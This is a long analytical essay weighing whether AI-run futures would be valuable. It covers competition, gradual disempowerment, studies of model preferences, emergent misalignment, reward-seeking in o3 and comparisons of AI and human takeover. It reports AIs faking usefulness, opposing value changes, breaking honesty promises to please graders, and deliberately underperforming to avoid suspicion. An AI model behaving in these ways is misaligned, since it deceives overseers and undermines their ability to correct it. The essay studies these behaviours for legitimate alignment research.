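The conditions for selection are easy to meet, so meeting them establishes very little about the outcome. Web browsers meet them too, as Hendrycks points out, and browsers have mostly become more useful because users chose among them. Dogs are friendly because people bred the friendly ones. As long as people decide which AIs to run, an AI that obviously harms its users should lose customers. Hendrycks replies that an AI can also succeed by only appearing useful, and that people will stop checking an AI once it has gone months or years without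 needing correction. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether buyers and regulators can tell useful AIs from those that only look useful.

AIs that are selfish toward humans might still treat one another well and live happily. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what would happen to people than as a judgement on an AI civilisation. Hendrycks adds, however, that evolution is also bad for the species it produces. Arms races between claws and shells, or toxins and antibodies, waste resources and often leave no species better off. A world of warring AIs could be miserable for the AIs if they can suffer and nothing ends the conflict.

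### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its instructions required. Scott Alexander had earlier imagined, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an economy that drifted away from human control until it had no connection with people. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to states and cultures and explain why the drift might occur.

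Like Levine, they think that large institutions serve people fairly well mainly because the institutions can't run without people. People spend their wages, so companies make what people want to buy. For over a century, pay for human work has been about 60 per cent of US output. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens, and so could a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after it had ruined its human believers.

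Fixing one institution can weaken another. For example, if the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people become dependent on the state at the same time as it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich while most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. The researchers compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

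David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that the comfortable phase might last a long time. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, but he expects the real danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that it runs short of something basic. A family living quietly on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the land could support millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving.

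But the beings who replace the family in that story might really be more deserving. If they were, Shiller would count the change as an improvement, at least if nobody used force. Wiblin put a version of this objection to Duvenaud, who called it a "weird corner case" for people to lose everything and still get a future they would have endorsed. Duvenaud expects competition to favour "locust-like" beings that grow for the sake of growing, though he allows that they might turn out to be "pretty cool". He also appeals to option value, as Christiano did, but that doesn't show the machine economy would be worthless.

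The oil states are real but limited evidence, because even they need human soldiers and officials, and nobody has ever observed a state that needs no people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. But people who were losing their jobs could still vote and strike for years, which might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that any country that slowed down alone would fall behind. If so, the outcome depends on whether countries can slow down together.

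### Patience, property and cooperation

The spenders in the example lost ground because they spent too early. If they had reinvested everything until there was no more room to grow, and only then begun to enjoy themselves, they would still have half of the total. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman. The reply is especially strong for space travel, because a probe that builds colonies already has to carry an enormous amount of information, and instructions to create happy lives at the end would add very little. If carrying those instructions cut the spenders' growth from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent, they would still have 49.9 per cent of the total after 500 years.

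On this view, competition favours agents who care about the distant future, whatever else they care about. That would save good values from elimination but give them no advantage, since a patient paperclip maximiser would do just as well. The result would depend on which values the competitors had at the start. Patient agents also have to keep their values intact throughout the competition and defend their property when it ends. A mind that had given up its feelings to stay competitive would need to have left reliable instructions for restoring them.

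Secure property would help both the patient and the impatient. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. Bostrom is more doubtful, because powerful competitors might steal or change the law, and the owners' heirs might want different things. A million people might all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, but each would leave it to the others to pay for them. Nobody yet owns the stars, so existing property rights would not stop the fastest colonisers from taking them.

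Competitors could agree to limit their competition. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, began drawing lots for fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. AIs might find such agreements easier if they could inspect one another's code. Assadi is wary of relying on such inspection, and describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that was dishonest but would look honest to expert readers. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

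Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. Before large ships existed, for instance, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands were safe because farmers couldn't reach them. To take invented figures, suppose the chance of no world government is 70 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination without one is 60 per cent, and the chance of no such advantage for defenders without either is 50 per cent. The chance that all three are absent is then 21 per cent. If competition would inevitably decide the future in that case, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent.

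Selection has also produced vampire bats that feed their hungry neighbours, and animals that can feel joy. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolution could favour cooperation among superintelligent AIs as well, partly because diminishing returns mean that an agent with plenty gives up little by sharing. This counts against the idea that competition always strips away everything good. But selection also produced agony, and it preserves feelings only when they are useful or are by-products of something useful. Nobody knows whether feelings would be useful to an AI.

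### The same pressure on human-directed futures

The tendency these models describe appears when many independent agents compete for scarce resources and pass on their traits, and nobody can restrain them. The agents don't have to be AIs. Bostrom's unconscious economy begins with human minds, and companies and states run by people would also compete for the stars. Competition therefore threatens the human-directed baseline as well as the AI civilisation.

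Suppose again that an AI civilisation is worth 5 and a human-directed future is worth 30, but unrestrained competition would reduce either to 1. The chances below are invented.

| Chance of unrestrained competition | AI civilisation | Human-directed future |
|---|---|---|
| None in either case | 5 | 30 |
| 50% in both cases | 3 | 15.5 |
| 10% among AIs, 90% among humans | 4.6 | 3.9 |

If humans and AIs are equally exposed to competition, the gap between their futures narrows, but the human future is still better. The AI future would be better only if AIs were much better than people at restraining one another. They might be, if they can make binding promises or if one of them rules alone. But they would also need a reason to protect worthwhile lives. Humans have one, because they are conscious and enjoy things that competition might eliminate. AIs that cared about neither consciousness nor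 enjoyment could keep a perfect peace in a world with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

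## What today's AI systems and the human record show

Whether AIs would care about consciousness and enjoyment depends largely on how people build them, and researchers can study this in existing systems. They can offer language models choices, observe what the models do with free time, and change the training to see how their behavior changes. The human record to compare this with is much longer, because people have held power over one another for thousands of years.

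Nobody has seen an AI run a country, so the AI studies cover only short tasks and conversations, often with older models. We know a great deal about how humans behave with power, but no human has had as much of it as a superintelligence might.

### Whether models have preferences, and whether they act on them

It makes little sense to credit a system with values if it answers at random. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for consistency. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made each model choose one of the two. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance that the AI prefers *x* to *y* is

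Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* scores one point more than *y* and the two variances add up to 1, the AI should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better such scores explained its choices. Larger models also seldom had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

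Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve to how much a model valued different numbers of lives, then used it to work out how many lives from one country the model would trade for a life from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny favouring any country. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, though most of them disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

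A superintelligence would govern by these exchange rates only if its rankings moved it to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found equally consistent rankings in seven newer models and then tried to use them as incentives. They asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that if an entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

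When the researchers simply told the models to try hard, their entries improved and won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better. They wrote worse when the prize was something harmful. So an aversion that developers had probably trained into the models affected their work, while their odd rankings of nations and religions did not. However, the models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, and improving an essay is only one way to act on a preference.

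*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) got clearer results by making 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They preferred questions similar to what they wrote when free to write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them over comfortable ones only about 14 per cent of the time, other things being equal. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences here too. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences inferred from models' choices describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do.

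These studies make it hard to argue that AIs are too muddled to have goals of any kind. They give much less support to the alarming reading of the exchange rates. The tendencies that do appear in models' behavior mostly concern their own work, and a preference such as disliking alphabetical sorting tells us little about what an AI would do if it controlled a galaxy.

### Models with nothing to do

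An AI that ran the future would have nobody to set its tasks, so it helps to know what models do when left alone. Anthropic looked at this in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of tasks, and some of the options were to opt out by doing nothing or ending the conversation. It ranked 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks below opting out, but only 7.9 per cent of beneficial ones.

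In another, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom." In at least 90 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or silence. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments recalls a "surreal night" of reading transcripts that all followed much the same course. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not intentionally trained this behaviour.

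When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before any of the bliss. What happened at turn 30 may have happened largely because they couldn't leave, so it may not show how AIs would spend eternity. If the copies were conscious and enjoying themselves, someone who cares only about experience might be satisfied with a universe full of these blissful conversations, though Yudkowsky would probably see it as the work of a mind without boredom.

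The pattern may also come more from having two copies of a model talk to each other than from any wish. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and found that each model drifted toward its own style whatever the topic. One explanation they mention for Claude's bliss is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every reply were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the thirtieth message would be more than four times as warm as the first.

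It also isn't true of all AIs. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reported 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Four of the models, including ones from Google and two Chinese companies, reached the blissful state. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models were better at refusing dangerous requests after these conversations, but one of them also improved after a conversation about arithmetic.

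The same researchers gave eight models a questionnaire about what kind of place the world is. On average, the models rated it less good, less safe and less alive than a large, mostly American sample of people did. The researchers could test only one model both before and after its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, and most of its negative outlook appeared only after that training. They suggest that training a model to watch for harm may teach it that the world is full of harm. If so, a model's outlook can be a side effect of training it for a particular job, and there is no reason to expect that outlook to suit a different job.

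### Good and bad character as a bundle

Developers choose most of what a model learns, but not everything it infers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, one of which began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the other version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

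GPT-4o again became more hostile, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still taught the model at least 90 per cent of the coding task. The original result was also partly due to the choice of questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the experimenters picked because the answers were interesting, but only about 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had chosen in advance.

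Other studies have found that the effect is sensitive to experimental details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used bad financial advice to produce it in a smaller model, and were surprised that about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it permanently. But the good answers happened to be longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made them the same length, they could make the model misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured amount of misalignment depends on which AI judges the answers and what cutoff it uses, and that some of what researchers count as hostility may be a general loss of competence.

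So the effect is real in some large models, but we shouldn't assume it holds for all of them. It matters here because of what it suggests about how a model stores its values. Writing bad code and threatening one's friends have little in common except that someone of bad character might do both. If models learn character traits together rather than separately, mistakes in their values will be correlated, which makes the fragility of value less worrying. But it also means that training a model to behave badly in one way can make the rest of its behavior worse.

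Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model's idea of how AIs behave comes from what people write about them. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch and varied only the texts about AI. The invented stories and articles they added made up about 1 per cent of the training data. They then gave each version thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The added texts described AIs in the same situations as the scenarios drawn from articles, but did not cover the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

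| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus texts about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus texts about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on examples of well-behaved AIs helped far more than training on examples of badly behaved ones hurt, and it helped even in situations the examples did not cover. The advantage lasted through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Among models that were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. Oddly, the version trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one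 at this stage. Good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give AIs decent values, because a modest amount of text made a large difference. It is also a reason not to talk about what "AI" values by default, since 1 per cent of the training text was enough to change the default. But the models were small, and they only chose between two answers.

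### The King Lear problem

People want to know how AIs will behave when humans are no longer in charge, but they can only observe how AIs behave while humans are. Some writers on AI safety call this the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him and disinherits the one who won't. The two act lovingly until he has given up his power, and then they turn him out into a storm.

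Good conduct under supervision may be weak evidence that an AI has good values. The length of the trial matters less than whether a bad AI would behave differently during it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the AIs a company might build have good values, and that 99 per cent of those would pass a year of supervised work. Bad AIs that know they have to look good might pass almost as often, say 95 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that an AI is good only from 90 to 90.4 per cent. If only 5 per cent of bad AIs passed, it would raise the chance to 99.4 per cent.

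Much of a modern model's training consists of attempting tasks and receiving a score from a grader, usually an automated one. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the difference by changing what the model believed about the grader.

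The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of made-up memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, not how AIs behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a piece of work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

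| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well, and more so than earlier in training, though someone who saw only the bottom right-hand figure would think it fairly trustworthy. The researchers saw a similar trend on harmless questions of style across 14 coding tests. With more training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while its choices between the other parties changed little.

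The released o3 had safety training, which these versions lacked, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version more honest than before. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably fix the problem. It might teach a model to care about honesty, or it might only teach it that graders reward honesty in more situations than it had thought. They cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got hold of the correct answers to a problem and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

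Nobody can say what a model that seeks approval would do if it ran a civilisation. If approval is its final goal, it has no clear aim once nobody is grading it, unless it takes over the grading and gives itself full marks indefinitely. If approval is a means to another goal, it no longer needs to please anyone. Either way, its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do next. Evidence from supervised AIs still has some value, because many faults show up even when a model is trying to look good, but it is much better evidence of how AIs behave as assistants than of how they would behave as rulers.

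### What people have done with power

Humans present the same problem, and people have given power to a great many flatterers. The difference is that we know what happened next.

Some of the human record is encouraging. For most of history slavery was legal nearly everywhere, and intelligent people defended it. Organised campaigns against it began in the 1780s, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it by law. Over roughly the same period, voting went from a privilege of a few men to a right that most countries at least claim to give every adult. People made these changes partly by arguing for them, and many of those who argued had nothing to gain from the changes themselves.

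Other parts of the record count against moral progress. People developed factory farming while countries were outlawing slavery, and the number of animals that suffer on farms has grown enormously. Women won the vote in most countries in the twentieth century, but Hitler, Stalin and Mao also ruled in that century, and Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions. There has been some progress, but the record as a whole is mixed.

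No single person was in control during the good parts of the human record. Slaves rebelled, reformers published, voters dismissed governments, and states that had abolished slavery pressured states that hadn't. Where one person could silence everyone else, much of this stopped. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the future would go well if many people shared power and could correct one another, but rather weak evidence that it would go well if one person controlled it.

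There are exceptions, such as Juan Carlos, who inherited most of Franco's powers in Spain in 1975 and helped turn the country into a democracy. But he hadn't seized those powers, and those who do seize power are not a random sample of people.

Even the worst tyrants depended on soldiers and officials, and they eventually died. Obedient AIs and better medicine might remove both limits.

### A human or an AI in sole charge

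Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a short research note that he describes as rough, compares AI rulers with human ones. He thinks that present models are much nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and that one would expect this from how each came about. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and life often still does. Developers reward AIs for being kind and helpful, and can watch them constantly and even monitor some of their thinking.

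A person who takes over the world is also likely to be worse than most. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed and to have more of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others) than most people. Humans can be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to hurt anyone for pleasure. Humans also make stupid mistakes, which could do great harm when they deal with threats from other powerful agents, though a dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid most of them. Davidson allows that a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less need to be cruel.

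Davidson also gives a good reason to doubt his own starting point. Future AIs will probably spend much less of their training on being kind to people and much more on completing tasks that a computer can grade. This could give them a drive to make progress every minute, or an aversion to a clock that shows they are behind schedule. If AIs with such drives were in charge, they might waste most of the future without meaning any harm. To counter this, he suggests developers could place a software-writing AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade it on how it treated them.

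Several readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought it was too favorable to AIs. One pointed out that AIs haven't faced the temptations humans face, and might behave much like us if they did. Models can be generous in economic games, but they have no use for the money. Another reader argued that systems that learn by trial and error often end up with goals quite different from the intended ones. This reader also argued that an AI that takes over is far more likely than a human to exterminate everybody, because almost everything people want involves other people.

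A third reader disputed the last point, arguing that past conquerors needed the people they spared, so their restraint is weak evidence of how someone who needs no one would act. If Hitler could have replaced anybody on Earth with something he preferred, he might well have killed most of humanity. A dictator who wanted company could also get it from AIs that were funnier and better looking than the people they replaced. The reply was that most people would still want other humans, and that even a terrible human regime leaves some chance of recovery, while extinction leaves none. It seems right that most people would want other humans, but it is less clear that whoever takes over the world would.

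### Judging only the AIs and people who seize power

Davidson himself raises the most serious difficulty for the argument. To judge a takeover, we have to look at the AIs and humans that took over, not at typical ones. An AI takeover would mean that something had gone badly wrong with the AI's training, so the average AI that took over might be disastrous even if the average AI were very good.

The figures below are invented to show how this works. They use a scale where an empty universe is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

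| | Share of the group | Value of a future it ruled | Chance that it seizes power | Share of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI | 90% | 0.8 | 1% | 15% |
| Bad AI | 10% | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| Decent human | 60% | 0.6 | 1% | 13% |
| Ruthless human | 40% | 0.2 | 10% | 87% |

In this example, the average AI is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the average human 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.44. A randomly chosen AI would therefore be a better choice to put in charge than a randomly chosen human. But good AIs seize power in only 0.9 per cent of all cases (90 per cent × 1 per cent), and bad ones in 5 per cent. The average value among AIs that seize power is therefore 0.8 × 0.9/5.9, or about 0.12, compared with about 0.25 for humans by the same calculation. Humans who seize power are thus better on average than AIs that do, even though AIs in general are much better than humans and ruthless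 people are ten times as likely as decent ones to seize power.

It has reversed because ruthless humans in this example still want some things worth having, while bad AIs create nothing of value. Human rule therefore can't score below 0.2, however strongly power attracts the ruthless, but AI rule can fall to zero. Davidson similarly says that we know roughly how much human values vary, while the values of future AIs could be almost anything.

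He nonetheless leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. One reason is that whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects laws, property and human decisions. An AI with excellent aims but no such respect might take over to do good. Developers might succeed in teaching kindness but fail to teach deference, which could be especially hard to teach. He also expects that even an AI whose training partly failed would care about things people recognise as worthwhile. Each of these claims, and each of the main objections, can be expressed as a change to a number in the table.

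| What changes | Average AI that seizes power | Average human who seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Good AIs seize power 5% of the time, because they want to do good and don't defer to people | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Bad AIs still create something people would value, worth 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Ruthless humans are cruel enough to make the future worse than nothing, at −0.2 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
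| Only half of all AIs are good, because of how developers train them | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Any one of the first three changes is enough to put the AI ahead. None of those three is far-fetched, and neither is the last. We can't tell from studies of present models which row is right, because they provide little evidence about which AIs would seize power or what a failed AI would want. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason for hope about how many AIs will be good, while the o3 results give some reason for worry. The need to condition on a takeover is a sound objection to inferring directly from the kindness of today's assistants that an AI usurper would be kind. It doesn't prove that the human would be better, and one LessWrong reader who thought Davidson's own arguments favoured the human added that this was very uncertain.

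The table also leaves out any future in which many people go on sharing power, which is what made the better parts of human history possible. Another reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* noted that the comparison is different for anyone deciding whether to work on alignment. Extra work makes a difference only in close cases, where alignment barely succeeds or barely fails, and an AI whose alignment barely failed may have kept many human values.

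In a handover, people would choose an AI by testing it, whereas a takeover selects for AIs willing to seize power. A reader asked a 2024 version of Claude whether a more powerful successor would serve as humanity's guardian for a fixed term. It replied that it would be very hesitant to take power and would work to make itself unnecessary. An AI that wanted power could give the same answer to get it. With the invented figures used earlier, where 99 per cent of good AIs and 95 per cent of bad ones pass their tests, an AI that people chose after testing would be worth about 0.72 on average, six times as much as one that seized power. Nearly all of that value comes from the assumption that 90 per cent of AIs are good to begin with. If only half were, the average after the same tests would be about 0.41.

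## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

Nobody can yet measure what share of future AIs would have good values, so people who need a number have to guess. Some guess how good an AI-run future would be, while others say whether they would accept one. These are different questions, since someone might expect AIs to build a wonderful civilisation and still refuse to make way for it, or expect a mediocre one and welcome it because the alternative was death.

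### Soares's odds

In his 2022 essay comparing misaligned AI with random aliens, Nate Soares also gave rough odds for how the future would go under different rulers. Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, had asked him to sort outcomes into seven classes. The percentages below follow from Soares's odds for one scenario, in which humans never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds, and no aliens interfere.

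| Outcome | Definition | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95 per cent of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
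| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 |

Soares was practically certain of utopia if people solved every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If they built one with anything like present methods, he expected a "valueless wasteland", which belongs in the unconscious meh class. He thought rule by a random alien species would on average be much better than an empty universe. But he expected most alien futures to be only pretty good or meh, partly because he put the odds at two or three to one against consciousness being common among advanced aliens. He gave strong dystopia almost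 no chance under any ruler.

The estimate of an 82 per cent chance of some kind of utopia may hardly conflict with MacAskill's estimate that a future in which humanity survives is worth 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be, though it sounds far more hopeful. Weak utopia covers a very wide range of futures. Soares thought that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, so a future that he calls a utopia might have less than a hundredth of the best possible value.

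The 82 per cent figure also doesn't account for aliens. Soares gave humans without superintelligence only a 20 per cent chance of keeping their part of the universe, with a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would take it and a 30 per cent chance that an AI which had escaped its alien makers would. That leaves about a 16 per cent chance (20 per cent of 82) of a utopia that humans make for themselves, so his beliefs about aliens alone lower the human baseline by four-fifths.

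One reader objected that the wording of the question settled the answer, since "misaligned" means bad and solving every problem means good. Someone replied by suggesting that "misaligned" describe an AI that takes permanent control and does something other than exactly what people wanted, whether close to their wishes or wildly different. The objection is partly right, because an AI future is then worse than the ideal by definition. But the definition doesn't settle how much worse, so Soares's "valueless" is a real prediction. Another reader gave up on the exercise because it wasn't clear whose values to use. The answer was to use one's own, so two readers could give the same odds while hoping for quite different futures.

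Soares called his numbers unstable and off the cuff, so they should not be treated as measurements. They are more useful for finding where he disagrees with other people. Barnett thinks that consciousness arises fairly easily, whereas Soares suspects that it is an accident of human evolution and that powerful minds don't need it. This disagreement has little to do with how AIs would behave, but it accounts for much of the difference between their views of an AI civilisation.

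### One estimate, two zero points

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate is more mixed. He thinks a universe under misaligned AI would be considerably better than one in which nobody ever made much use of distant galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than one in which no spacefaring civilisation came from Earth, because aliens might have used the same galaxies better.

He guessed that perhaps half of the value would come from what the AI wanted and the other half from "acausal trade", in which civilisations that can never communicate do each other favours because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI that didn't care about happiness might create some for a distant civilisation that did. People who think such trade is impossible would have to halve his estimate, but might not realise this if they saw only the total.

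Leaving trade aside, Greenblatt guessed that a future under human control would have about two thirds of the value he would expect if his own considered values were in charge, and that one under AI control would have about a ninth. That makes the AI future roughly a sixth as good as the human one. He stressed that he had very little confidence in these figures, which apply only to AIs that have succeeded in taking power.

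Another participant in the discussion thought a universe under misaligned AI had negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to suffering-focused ethics. Greenblatt guessed that, for the same computing power, the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good. But he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to produce the worst ones, and he expected civilisations to gain more from trade than they lost to threats.

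### The chance of utopia and the chance of doom

Many forecasts give only the probability of a disaster. For example, in February 2026, 59 respondents to a survey on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34 per cent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These outcomes include both a dead planet and a prosperous one under kind AI rulers, so a supporter of handing control to AI might count some of them as successes.

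Some utilitarians think the chance of doom is the wrong number to concentrate on anyway. One of them compared three outcomes:

1. An AI escapes control and creates nothing of value.
2. A superintelligence with ordinary human values settles every reachable galaxy, with ten billion happy people around each star.
3. A superintelligence uses every last joule of energy to produce good experiences.

This utilitarian estimates that the universe of pure bliss would contain at least 10¹⁵ times as much wellbeing as the happy human future. Suppose doom has a 50 per cent chance, bliss has a one-in-a-million chance, and the happy human future has the rest. If the human future is worth 1, it contributes about 0.5 to the expected total, while bliss contributes at least a billion. Saving humanity from certain doom would then matter less than a tiny increase in the chance of bliss.

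Readers found several problems with the calculation. Ten billion people per star is a strangely low figure for a superintelligence, since Earth alone may soon support that many without one. (Multiplying the figure by a million would still leave the bliss a billion times better.) An AI that gave half the universe to bliss and half to something else would also be about half as good as one that gave all of it to bliss, and is probably more likely. The calculation's author accepted that objection, saying that the original framework was wrong and that what mattered was the share of influence utilitarian values would have, as well as the chance of misalignment.

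Treating doom and utopia as rivals raises a further problem. If people removed the 50 per cent chance of doom and the other two outcomes kept their relative odds, the chance of bliss would double to two in a million, which is worth as much as doubling it directly. Preventing doom is unimportant in this calculation only if every future it saves is an ordinary human one.

The calculation also assumes that an AI outside human control has no chance of creating the bliss. If the chance were one in a million, the AI future would be worth a billion on the same scale, far more than a guaranteed happy human one. Anyone who counts value this way has to estimate how likely different AIs are to want bliss, rather than assume the chance is zero. People who think a universe of pure pleasure would be a terrible waste can reject the whole comparison, as several readers did.

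### What experts expect for digital minds

Larger groups have considered a narrower question, whether the lives of conscious machines would go well. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, among them digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those whose lives could go at least roughly as well or as badly as a typical human's.

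The median respondent thought there was a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will ever create one. The median estimate of the chance that somebody will do so was 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. The median respondent also expected that, within ten years of the first digital mind, digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans.

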